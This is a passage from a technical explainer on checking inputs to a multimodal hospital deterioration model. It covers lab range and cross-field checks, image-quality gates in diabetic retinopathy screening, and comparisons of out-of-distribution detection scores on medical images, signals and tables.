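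For a new scanner, checking the machine's name in the header gives much the same warning with almost no effort. The network could be more useful when a machine develops a fault or someone changes its settings. Caetano and colleagues had no images from faulty machines, so they X-rayed a clock at different doses and distances as a substitute. The network almost perfectly separated images taken at altered settings from those taken at the normal one, but X-rays of a clock vary much less than X-rays of patients.

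### Tables: impossible values and missing tests

Range checks on laboratory results need limits based on what is possible rather than what is healthy. A normal potassium is roughly 3.5 to 5.3 mmol/L, but a patient with kidney failure may have 7.5 and be in immediate danger. Rejecting that value would remove the most important number in the table. The invented system therefore accepts anything from 1.5 to 10 mmol/L.

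Cross-field checks test whether values are consistent with each other. For example, diastolic blood pressure cannot exceed systolic, and a blood sample cannot be taken before the patient was born. Comparing potassium with calcium can reveal contamination, because some collection tubes contain potassium EDTA, an additive that prevents clotting by binding calcium. If a little of it gets into the wrong tube, the potassium result rises and the calcium result falls. A potassium of 7.5 with a very low calcium may therefore be an artefact, even though each value is possible on its own. The results could also be real, so staff should repeat the test rather than ignore them.

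Missing results need different treatment because doctors do not order tests at random. For example, they measure lactate when they suspect sepsis or shock. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a lactate result, and that 40 of those 200 deteriorate, compared with 32 of the other 800. The risk is 20% with a result and 4% without one, even before considering the lactate value. A model that receives a marker for "not measured" can learn this difference.

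The same "not measured" marker becomes dangerous when the data feed fails. If lactate results stop arriving, the system records "not measured" for everyone, and patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the test now resemble the low-risk group. The gate can avoid this by checking orders as well as results. The absence of a result is information about the patient when nobody ordered the test, but an order with no result after four hours suggests a delay or a fault. A sudden fall in the share of patients with a lactate result, from 20% to almost none, also suggests a feed failure.

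*Making AI Algorithms Safer* links how often laboratory tests are done to staffing, workflow and bedside testing devices, as well as to severity of illness. If the hospital starts measuring lactate in every new admission, the presence of a result will be a much weaker indicator of risk. The paper also identifies the precise mapping of inputs between record systems as an obstacle to using such models. For example, a new bedside analyser might file lactate under a code the system does not recognise, so the model never receives the results.

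### Three faults at 14:00

Three days after her first X-ray, the woman with pneumonia is still on the ward. At 14:00 the system gathers her data again, and three of the inputs have problems.

Her latest X-ray is still the one from 09:20 on the first day. It is now 76 hours and 40 minutes old, past the 48-hour limit, so it fails the age check. The system treats her as a patient without an X-ray, and the screen shows "no recent X-ray" beside the score. The failed check alone is not a reason to order another X-ray. How much staff can trust a score without an image depends on how the model combines its modalities.

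Half an hour earlier, the laboratory sent a potassium result of 14.8 mmol/L. The result is recent, has her record number and is in the right units, but it is above the limit of 10. The same sample has a calcium of 0.6 mmol/L, about a quarter of normal, which suggests contamination with EDTA. The system uses that morning's potassium of 4.2 instead and requests a repeat sample, because her potassium may have changed since then.

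One of the patient's ECG leads came off at 13:52, and her heart rate now reads zero. The range check has to accept zero because that is the true reading in some cardiac arrests. The quality check finds a flat ECG, poor electrode contact and a regular pulse of 92 beats per minute at her finger, so it treats the lead as detached. The model receives the pulse rate in place of the heart rate, and a nurse reattaches the lead.

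A stricter gate might withhold the whole score whenever any modality failed a check. If each of the three modalities failed 5% of the time, independently of the others, 86% of scores (0.95³) would remain, and the ward would lose about 1,370 of its 9,600 scores a day.

### What strict gates cost in eye clinics

The best-known example of this drawback comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading. A Google system could in principle return a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They describe a tension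 between its quality thresholds and the photographs that clinics with few resources could produce.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poorer ones to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed healthy eyes and the appointments were unnecessary, and they lost time retaking or editing images. Slow connections added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to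 90 seconds, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

Rejection remained common in later work. In a subsequent Thai trial, quality thresholds rejected 8% to 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated Google's system, which has a European CE mark, on photographs of 4,537 patients from routine screening. The system classed photographs from 947 patients (20.9%) as ungradable, compared with 596 (13.1%) for specialists, so specialists could grade at least 351 of the cases it rejected. The developers had chosen a strict threshold to give the disease model better images. The system rejected photographs from 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger patients. Brant and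 colleagues suggest that clouding within the eye and pupils that do not widen fully may explain the difference.

Poschkamp and colleagues show how much checking inputs can change a device's apparent accuracy. They compared two devices with an ophthalmologist's examination in 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, rejected 25.5% of the patients for poor image quality, and another 7.8% had no usable set of images. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that 96.1% of patients had gradable images in the trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation. The German centre did not use drops to widen patients' pupils, which probably explains part of the difference.

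IDx-DR gave a result for 183 of the 313 German patients with more than mild disease, and detected the disease in 165 of them. Its sensitivity was therefore 90% among patients with a result, but 53% among all 313. The clinic could avoid missing the 130 diseased patients without a result by referring everyone who didn't get one. An ophthalmologist would then have to examine 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them because they had no result. More than mild disease was also more common among patients without a result (23%) than among the rest (16%), so a developer who reports accuracy only for accepted cases leaves out many of the patients who most need care.

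RetCAD handled poor images differently, flagging 7% of the patients but still giving each of them a disease score. Its sensitivity was only 70% among patients with images. Poschkamp and colleagues raised sensitivity to 94% by lowering the score at which patients are referred, which also increased false referrals, so the looser quality check was probably not the main reason for the low sensitivity.

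Rejection rates depend heavily on the setting and on how a device groups its images. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that EyeArt, which is authorised in both the United States and Europe, could grade 99.8% of 1,996 images in a Spanish programme. In the Oslo pilot described in *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, the same device reported both eyes as ungradable whenever one was. Human readers also apply different standards, and the share of images they called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27% in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*.

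A high acceptance rate can mean that the gate is too loose. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study, a system accepted 99.5% of eyes. It identified only four of the 50 eyes, out of 686, that human graders had called ungradable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens. These patients need an eye examination whatever their retinas look like, but staff have no reason to arrange one if the gate accepts the photograph.

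Taking better images is the safest way to reduce rejections, but it requires staff time. In a New Zealand pilot that trained lay health workers to photograph eyes, some patients may have had to return because their images were unusable. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes the early days of the pilot as highly stressful, and the workers needed several weeks of on-site support.

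In the invented system, rejecting an X-ray does less harm than it did in the eye clinics, because the system can still score the patient from the signals and the table. But patients who are breathless or cannot sit up are likely to have the worst X-rays, so a strict gate would most often reject images from those at highest risk. Before choosing a threshold, the team should compare rejection rates by age, ward and severity of illness, and measure the system's accuracy on all patients, including those whose X-rays it rejects. The team should keep counting rejections after release. If the rate for one portable machine rises from 5% to 15% in a week, an engineer should inspect the machine before anyone adjusts the gate.

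## Measuring how unfamiliar an image, a signal or a record is

An input can pass every check in the gate and still be unlike the training data. A sharp, correctly labelled chest X-ray may show a disease that no training patient had, and 30 plausible laboratory values may form a combination that no training patient had. Monitors use OOD scores to catch such cases. Some scores need only the primary model's output, some need its embeddings, and others are computed from the raw input without the primary model. This matters when a hospital buys a model, because the vendor may supply only the final risk estimate.

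### Five scores and the access they need

A classifier usually computes one raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. In the table, z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, x is the input, and h is its embedding. A higher score in the table always means a less familiar input.

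| Score | Formula | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − (largest probability) | The model's probabilities |
| Energy | −log(exp z₁ + exp z₂ + …) | The logits |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) | The embedding, plus the mean μ and covariance matrix S of the training embeddings |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from h to the k-th closest training embedding | The embedding, plus a stored set of training embeddings |
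| Density or reconstruction error | −log p(x), or the squared difference between x and a rebuilt copy of x | No access to the primary model, but enough familiar data to train a second model |

Maximum softmax probability works if the model's top probability is lower for unfamiliar inputs. The energy score also uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 5 and 3 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 1 and −1, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. Their energies are −5.1 and −1.1, so the energy score ranks the input with the smaller logits as less familiar.

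Neither score helps much in the invented system, because its final network has a single output and both scores can be calculated from the risk already shown on the ward screen. If developers treat that output as one logit and set the other to zero, the energy equals log(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. The energy is −0.25 for the woman with pneumonia, whose predicted risk is 22%, and −0.04 for the man who was bleeding internally, whose predicted risk is 4%. An energy threshold that flagged him would also flag every stable patient with a predicted risk of 4% or lower. A threshold on maximum softmax probability would flag the patients whose predicted risk is closest to 50%.

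Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the average training embedding, adjusting for how much each value in the embedding varies and how the values vary together. Developers often compute a separate average for each class, such as patients who deteriorated and patients who did not, and use the distance to the nearest average.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Suppose the training patients form two clusters, one surgical and one medical. The overall average lies in the empty space between them, so a patient there would have a Mahalanobis distance near zero but no close neighbours. However, the monitor has to store the training embeddings. These take up only about 200 megabytes for 100,000 X-rays with 512 numbers each, but a vendor may be reluctant to hand over data derived from patients.

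The scores in the last row come from a second model, which developers train on the inputs alone. A density model estimates how probable an input is. An autoencoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it, and developers assume it will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly.

### Mahalanobis distance by hand

Creatinine and urea are blood results that both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose each is standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One patient has the values (2, 2), both well above average, and another has (2, −2), a high creatinine with a low urea. Each value alone is equally ordinary, since about 5% of patients lie at least two standard deviations from the mean. The squared straight-line distance from the average is also the same for both patients, 2² + 2² = 8.

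The sum and difference of two standardised features are uncorrelated, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared sum divided by the variance of the sum, plus the squared difference divided by the variance of the difference. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 for the sum and 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the difference.

| Patient | Sum | Difference | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
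|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 16/3.6 + 0/0.4 = 4.4 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 4 | 0/3.6 + 16/0.4 = 40 |

If the two results follow a normal distribution, the share of familiar patients beyond a squared distance d is exp(−d/2). That is 11% for d = 4.4 and two in a billion for d = 40. Real laboratory values have longer tails, so the second figure is not reliable, but the combination of results at d = 40 is still worth checking. It could come from a laboratory error, or from kidney failure in a patient whose liver, which makes urea, is also failing. Both patients would have passed separate range checks on creatinine and urea.

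### Why near-OOD patients are harder to detect

Near-OOD patients are hard to detect because most of their values are also common among familiar patients. Suppose patients from a new ward have an average creatinine half a standard deviation above the training average, with the same spread. Even a detector built with knowledge of this difference could reach an AUROC of at most 0.64 from creatinine. A detector fitted only to familiar patients has to treat high and low values as equally suspicious, which lowers its AUROC to 0.54. If the difference were five standard deviations, both detectors would exceed 0.99.

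A change in one direction is harder to detect with the Mahalanobis distance when the embedding has many dimensions. If 512 embedding numbers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance of a familiar X-ray averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A new disease that moves the embedding by five standard deviations in one direction adds only 25 to this average, which is less than the ordinary variation between familiar X-rays. The AUROC would be about 0.71, compared with about 0.84 for the same change in the 128 signal dimensions, 0.96 in the 30 table columns and 0.999 with just two features. A grossly unfamiliar image usually changes many of the 512 numbers, so it still stands out.

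Developers can reduce the noise with principal component analysis, which replaces the 512 numbers with a smaller set that captures most of their variation, but this risks discarding the direction in which the new disease would have shown up.

### Medical images: embeddings do better than probabilities

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. Besides the brain scans, they used microscope images of tumour cells and video frames from gallbladder operations. They trained one classifier for each kind of image and computed the detectors' scores from it without retraining. The near-OOD images included other tumour types, unfamiliar surgical instruments and brains damaged by strokes. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for separating these images from familiar ones.

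| Score | Tumour cells | Gallbladder surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

ViM combines the energy score with the part of an embedding that lies in directions where training images hardly vary, which in the two-feature example is the difference between creatinine and urea. Scores that used embeddings did best on average, but the results depended heavily on the images, so a hospital cannot assume that a detector that works on brain scans will work on its X-rays. Even for ViM, when one kind of error (false alarms or missed images) was held to 5%, the other averaged 49%. These results may also be optimistic, because Gutbrod and colleagues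 tuned the detectors on other near-OOD images, which a hospital facing an unexpected change would not have.

One method had a much higher average, 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading. It adds up Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, weighted using example OOD images. The early layers respond to edges and colours, so the method is good at detecting a change of equipment. It did much worse at detecting a different type of tumour cell when the scanner and institution were familiar. In the invented hospital, it might detect the new portable X-ray machine at once but miss a new lung disease imaged on the old one.

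The surgical images show that probabilities can mislead. When the classifier labelled a familiar image as a grasper, a type of surgical forceps, its average probability was 79%. On images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs, its average probability for the same label was 94%. The embeddings of the robotic instruments lay close to those of graspers, and the classifier had no "none of these" option.

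Embeddings mainly preserve the information that the model's task requires, so a detector that relies on them can miss other unusual features. Many detectors struggled to recognise surgical frames with moderate smoke. The smoke often covered only the background, and the classifier's task was to identify instruments, so its embeddings probably contained little information about the smoke. That may be harmless if the prediction is unaffected. But an embedding from a model that predicts deterioration may also contain little information about a small tumour, so a low OOD score doesn't mean that the X-ray shows nothing unusual.

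### Why rankings from everyday photographs may not carry over

Researchers often compare detectors on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Gutbrod and colleagues compared their medical results with results from ImageNet and found that the detectors ranked differently. Scores computed from probabilities or logits tended to do better on the photographs, while scores computed from embeddings did better on the medical images. ViM came closest to working on both, with an average AUROC of 0.72 on ImageNet.

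They suggest, without testing this explanation, that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their embeddings form tighter clusters. Pixel brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in two of their medical datasets, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. The number of classes probably also matters because, when no class fits, the largest probability can fall as low as 0.1% with 1,000 classes but only to 50% with two. A hospital should therefore compare detectors on medical images, preferably of the same type as its own and with a model that makes the same kind of prediction.

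### Risk models can reverse the score

The type of prediction matters because most OOD scores come from research on classifiers, whereas the invented system predicts the risk of an event. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on models that predict how long patients with head and neck cancer will live or remain free of various kinds of relapse. They split CT scans of 2,366 patients by scanner setting, for example treating scans with 2 mm slices as familiar and scans with 2.5 mm slices as OOD. Four settings and four outcomes gave 16 models, and each test compared 100 familiar scans with 100 OOD scans.

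For models that predicted survival, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.41, so more often than not it ranked familiar scans as stranger than OOD scans. Zhao and colleagues attribute this reversal to the meaning of the logits. A large logit in their survival models indicates a higher risk of an event, whereas in a classifier it is evidence for an answer. Familiar scans produced strongly negative logits because most patients survive the early intervals, while OOD scans produced logits closer to zero. Larger logits mean lower energy, so the OOD scans looked more familiar. The energy formula for the invented system would produce the same reversal if an unfamiliar X-ray raised the predicted risk.

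Zhao and colleagues propose a score for survival models. A hazard is the risk of an event in one time interval for patients who have reached that interval without one. The score subtracts the average training hazard from the patient's predicted hazard in each interval and adds up the differences. It had the highest average AUROC for every outcome, but these averages were only 0.56 to 0.59. Because the average training hazard is the same for everyone, the score ranks patients exactly by their total predicted hazard. This is a serious flaw for clinical use, since a monitor using the score would flag the sickest patients, whether or not their data were unusual.

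The study also suggests that how easily a detector finds a change in scanner settings may be a poor guide to how much the change harms the model's accuracy. Across the 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the correlation between the detector's AUROC and the model's loss of accuracy was only 0.26. The estimates are rough, because a single AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.08 with 100 scans on each side, and the three less common outcomes would have occurred in only about 6 to 13 of every 100 patients.

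### Detectors that do not use the primary model

If a vendor won't provide embeddings, the hospital can judge the X-rays with a separate model, such as a vision-language model, which is trained to match images with text. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, compared each image with descriptions of the familiar categories and flagged it if none fitted well. For retinal photographs, the familiar categories were healthy eyes and diabetic eye disease. A softmax-based score had an AUROC of 0.54 for detecting other eye diseases and 0.42 for detecting photographs from a different type of camera. More detailed descriptions raised these figures to 0.67 and 0.88.

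No method in the study was best for every kind of change, and one result contradicts the rule that far-OOD images are easy to detect. With more detailed descriptions, the radiology model reached an AUROC of 0.68 for COVID-19 pneumonia, a disease outside its familiar categories, but only 0.13 for everyday photographs. This happened because some medical models put nearly all the photographs into a single category with high confidence. A general model with little medical training detected the photographs with an AUROC of 0.99, although it could not classify the medical images. Ju and colleagues used about 200 to 300 images in each group, so small differences between methods mean little.

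Density models can fail on far-OOD images as well. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, tested one called GLOW on six sets of small medical images. Its average AUROC was 0.56 for near-OOD images. For images from entirely different datasets it was 0.35, which means GLOW usually rated them as more probable than familiar images.

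A highly probable input can still be strange. Suppose an image is a list of 512 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable list is all zeros, roughly a blank grey film. Its sum of squares is 0, but almost every real list has a sum of squares between 400 and 620, because some numbers are always high and others low. A typicality score therefore measures how far an input's log-probability is, in either direction, from the usual log-probability of familiar inputs. The blank film would be 16 standard deviations away. A related score in Abdi and colleagues' comparison averaged 0.77 for near-OOD images and 0.86 for far-OOD ones.

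Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds noise to an image in five steps and checks whether the network's estimates change as they do for familiar images. A single model trained on a large medical dataset averaged 0.83 for near-OOD images and 0.94 for far-OOD ones. But some of these tests treated healthy images as familiar and diseased ones as OOD. That suits a search for rare disease but not the invented system, for which pneumonia is a familiar condition and a monitor that flagged every patient with it would be useless.

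### Tables: extreme values can make a model more confident

Confidence has been an equally poor sign of unfamiliar input in tables of patient data. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, Ulmer and colleagues were among the first to compare OOD detectors on medical tables, in 2020, and found the problem unsolved. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own 2023 benchmark covers 24 detectors and three types of neural network. They trained the networks to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care.

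With MIMIC-IV as the familiar database and eICU as the foreign one, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.13 on the simplest network, because the network was usually more confident about foreign patients than familiar ones. Its AUROC was 0.66 on a transformer, a type of network that weighs its inputs against one another. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94 or higher on all three networks.

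Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used a test devised by Ulmer's group, in which they multiplied one of a patient's values by 10, 100 or 1,000. Larger errors should be easier to detect. On one type of network with MIMIC-IV data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.72 to 0.82 and then 0.85 as the factor increased. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.52 to 0.38 and then 0.23.

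The fall occurs because many networks are roughly linear far from their training data, so a prediction can look more certain as the input becomes more absurd. Suppose a standardised value of 2 produces a logit of 1, or a probability of 73%. A value of 20 then produces a logit of about 10, or 99.995%. In the invented system, the range checks would stop most of these errors before any OOD score was needed, so a table score is worth adding only if it finds unusual combinations of plausible values.

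The evidence is weakest for records. In MIMIC-IV, the best detector separated heart patients in one intensive-care unit from patients in other units with an AUROC of 0.80, but no detector did much better than chance when the split was by age. Some of this failure is unavoidable, because a patient of 69 may have much the same results as one of 71. The failure is harmless if the model is equally accurate for both age groups, but it could do harm if the same readings carry a different risk at 40 than at 80. The benchmark also left out patients with missing values in the columns it used, whereas a ward monitor has to score patients who never had a lactate test.

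*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, also reports difficulty detecting subtle differences. It still gives a reason to keep working on detection, because in studies of intensive-care quality and the risk of falls, predictions were less accurate for OOD patients than for others. This is compatible with the weak correlation in *CURE-OOD*, because OOD patients can have worse predictions on average even if the most detectable differences are not the most harmful.

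### Signals: new diseases and changed equipment

General research on signals also supports using embeddings. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on half the classes in each of 13 datasets and used the other half as OOD. Most detectors performed poorly. The best ones modelled the embeddings of each familiar class, for instance by compressing an embedding with principal component analysis, rebuilding it and measuring the error. This method resembles the embedding part of ViM.

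The six fastest detectors took less than a quarter of a millisecond per case, so speed was not an obstacle. But the datasets included handwriting, racket sports and road traffic, and several had fewer than 200 training examples. For bedside signals, Gungor and colleagues' results justify little more than trying embedding scores first.

Results on medical recordings are more mixed. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, used 21,799 ten-second ECGs, each labelled with one or more of five broad diagnoses. In each of four experiments, they removed one disease group from the training data and tested whether a detector could recognise it as unfamiliar. Their main detector, Deep SVDD, is a separate network trained to map familiar recordings close to a fixed point. A recording's OOD score is its squared distance from that point. The familiar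 recordings included both healthy ECGs and the remaining diseases, so the network did not learn to treat all disease as unfamiliar.

In a second set of tests, Ibrahim and colleagues also added electrode noise to about one recording in six. They measured the share of recordings that the whole system either classified correctly or rightly rejected. Adding Deep SVDD in front of a small classifier raised this share by 15 to 19 percentage points over a classifier that never rejected anything. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because they chose each method's best threshold using the test results. Two of the four researchers also work for NXP, a chip maker whose software tools the team used in the tests.

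The main alternative was Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with parts of the network randomly switched off and measures how much the answers differ. It used 53 millijoules per recording, compared with 2 to 7 for the system with Deep SVDD. That difference matters in a battery-powered patch but not on a hospital server that scores 400 patients an hour. On a chip designed for neural networks, with a larger energy allowance, dropout was slightly better at recognising unseen diseases. Information from the classifier can therefore help to detect unfamiliar signals, provided it is more than a single probability.

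A change in how a signal is recorded may call for a different detector. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) studied recordings of the brain's electrical activity from two hospital datasets with more than 1,000 patients each. The researchers altered familiar recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as changing the sampling rate, swapping electrodes or applying the wrong filter. Scores from the classifier, including maximum softmax probability and energy, largely failed to detect these changes. Scores from a separate model of the recordings, including typicality, detected them considerably better, and detection improved as the changes became more severe.

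In the clinical tasks, however, both kinds of score helped predict the classifier's errors. Bomatter and Gouk conclude that classifier scores reflect uncertainty about the answer, even on familiar recordings, while scores from the separate model reflect unfamiliarity. A monitor can use both, but staff should know which one raised the alarm so that the right person responds. A nurse can move a swapped electrode, but a cardiologist or neurologist may need to read an ambiguous recording.

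### Choosing a detector for each modality

No published study has tested these scores on a model exactly like the invented one, so the choices below are starting points for a hospital's own comparison.

| Modality | Start with | If embeddings are unavailable | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Mahalanobis distance on the 128-number embedding | Deep SVDD or a typicality score from a separate model of the signals | Changes in filtering or electrodes that barely affect the embedding |
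| X-rays | Mahalanobis distance on the 512-number embedding, after reducing its dimensions | A simple filter for images that are not chest X-rays, then a diffusion model | A new disease on a familiar machine |
| Table | Mahalanobis distance or an autoencoder on the 30 standardised values | The same, since neither needs an embedding | Patients who differ only slightly from the training population |

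The filter for grossly wrong images can be simple. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that older machine-learning methods may be enough to separate retinal photographs from other images, and that they are faster and easier to interpret. Comparing pixel brightness is worth trying on a new X-ray machine, because Gutbrod and colleagues note that such methods can sometimes match deep networks at detecting changed equipment. If a brightness histogram does as well as the 512-number embedding, the histogram is the better choice because an engineer can see what changed.

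The familiar data should cover the patients for whom the system is intended, including the very ill. If developers fit the score only to stable patients, it will act as a second, cruder risk score and flag anyone who is deteriorating. Developers also need enough cases. The covariance matrix for 512 numbers has 131,328 separate entries, and if it is estimated from 512 X-rays or fewer, it has no inverse and the formula cannot be used. Several thousand X-rays would be safer. Reducing the embedding to 50 numbers cuts the entries to 1,275.

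Developers need to decide how to handle missing values before computing a distance. If the system fills in a missing lactate with the average, the patient will look more ordinary than they are. If it marks the gap with an impossible value, every patient without a lactate result will look extreme. It is safer to calculate the distance from only the values present, using the part of the covariance matrix that covers them, and to compare it with the distances of familiar patients who have the same number of results.

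The team should then compare the candidates on changes the hospital expects, such as X-rays from another machine or patients from a ward missing from the training data, and report the result for each change separately. An average can hide the fact that a detector misses every new disease if it flags the images from every new machine. A score that does no better than chance on any relevant change should not be used. With a 5% false-alarm rate and hourly signals from 400 patients, it would produce about 480 false alarms a day with no benefit.

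Even three good scores can miss an unusual combination of inputs, because each score covers only one modality. A clear chest X-ray and a rapidly falling oxygen saturation are each familiar, but together they may mean that the patient has a clot in the lung or that the X-ray belongs to someone else. A monitor has to compare the modalities with each other to detect such combinations.

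## Monitoring how the model combines its inputs

The simplest way to monitor three modalities together is to compute one OOD score on the joined list of 670 numbers. This score covers every input, but the ordinary variation of two modalities can hide a fault in the third.

### Why one score for all inputs can miss a fault

If the 670 numbers are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares. For d numbers, this sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose a unit conversion error moves one laboratory value by 6.3 standard deviations but leaves it within the limits of the range check. The squared distance rises by about 6.3², or 40, whether the score covers the 30 table values or all 670 numbers, but its normal standard deviation is about 7.7 for the 30 values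 and 37 for all 670.

| Numbers in the score | Standard deviation of the squared distance | Size of the rise | Faults caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only (30) | 7.7 | 5.2 standard deviations | 97% |
| All three modalities (670) | 36.6 | 1.1 standard deviations | 29% |

The values in real embeddings are neither independent nor normally distributed, so a hospital's own figures will differ. A fault that affects only a few of many values will still tend to be diluted in the same way. Scoring each modality separately avoids this problem but requires three thresholds and creates three sources of false alarms.

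### A normal X-ray from the wrong patient

Separate OOD scores can miss inputs that are normal individually but unusual together. In the earlier mix-up, the X-ray filed under the name of the woman with pneumonia shows the clear lungs of the man in the next bed. It gets a low score because the training data contained thousands of clear X-rays. Her signals also get a low score because many training patients had pneumonia. Only the combination of clear lungs with fast breathing and low oxygen saturation is unusual.

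A monitor can detect this by predicting the X-ray embedding from the other inputs and measuring how far the real one is from the prediction. Suppose one standardised number measures breathing effort, another measures shadowing on the X-ray, and their correlation in familiar patients is 0.6. The expected shadowing is then 0.6 times the breathing effort, and real values scatter around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8. The woman's breathing effort is 1.5, so her shadowing should be about 0.9, but the man's X-ray has a value of −1.3. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the X-ray value is 2.2 below the prediction, which is 2.75 standard deviations.

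Most mix-ups would be less obvious, because many patients have similar lungs. With a 5% false-alarm rate, this check would catch only 18% of randomly swapped X-rays. Checking ten independent pairs of numbers with the same correlation would raise that to 57%. A swap adds about 11 to the sum of the ten squared gaps, or 2.5 standard deviations. It also adds about 11 to the squared Mahalanobis distance on all 670 numbers, but that is only 0.3 standard deviations, so a swap would barely stand out in this joint score even though the score accounts for the correlations.

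A monitor can also check the X-ray against the patient's sex and age in the table, because networks can estimate sex and approximate age from a chest X-ray. This would probably catch the man's X-ray in the woman's record, but not an X-ray of another 71-year-old woman. Neither check proves a mix-up, so staff should first confirm whose X-ray it is. If it is hers, they should look for a medical explanation, such as a clot in the lung.

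### Testing a model with one modality missing

The harm done by a wrong or missing X-ray depends on how much the model relies on X-rays. Developers can measure this reliance with a masking test, in which they hide one modality from the model for patients with complete data and see how much its predictions get worse.

In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) ran a masking test on a model that combines an echocardiogram (an ultrasound video of the heart) with an ECG to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. They trained the fusion network once on complete data, then replaced one modality's embedding with zeros without retraining, to see how a system already in use behaves when an input disappears. The table gives results for 245 test cases. AUROC measures how well the model identifies patients with an ejection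 fraction of 40% or less, a common cut-off for one type of heart failure.

| Inputs | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram and ECG | 10.28 | 0.766 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.13 | 0.750 |
| ECG only | 18.57 | 0.693 |

An error of 18.57 points could make a normal ejection fraction of 58% look like 39%. AUROC fell much less than the error rose, possibly because the zeros pushed many predictions in the same direction without changing the patients' ranking much. A team that looked only at AUROC would underestimate the damage, since doctors act on the value itself. The results come from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

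The zeros may also cause part of the damage, since the fusion network never received them in training. The invented system's developers should mask the X-ray with the fixed list it uses when there is no image, because zeros would test a situation that does not arise on the ward.

In MuteBench, Zheng and colleagues instead made the training data as incomplete as the test data, randomly removing 20% or 50% of the inputs from both. They tested six fusion models on nine datasets. One task, built from 5,100 intensive-care episodes in MIMIC-IV, combines hourly measurements, images, ECGs and text. These are the AUROCs for that task.

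| Model | Complete data | 20% of inputs missing | 50% of inputs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseMoE | 0.811 | 0.777 | 0.736 |
| Maestro | 0.805 | 0.777 | 0.729 |
| CLIMB | 0.782 | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.696 |
| MIRA | 0.741 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| ShaSpec | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.615 |

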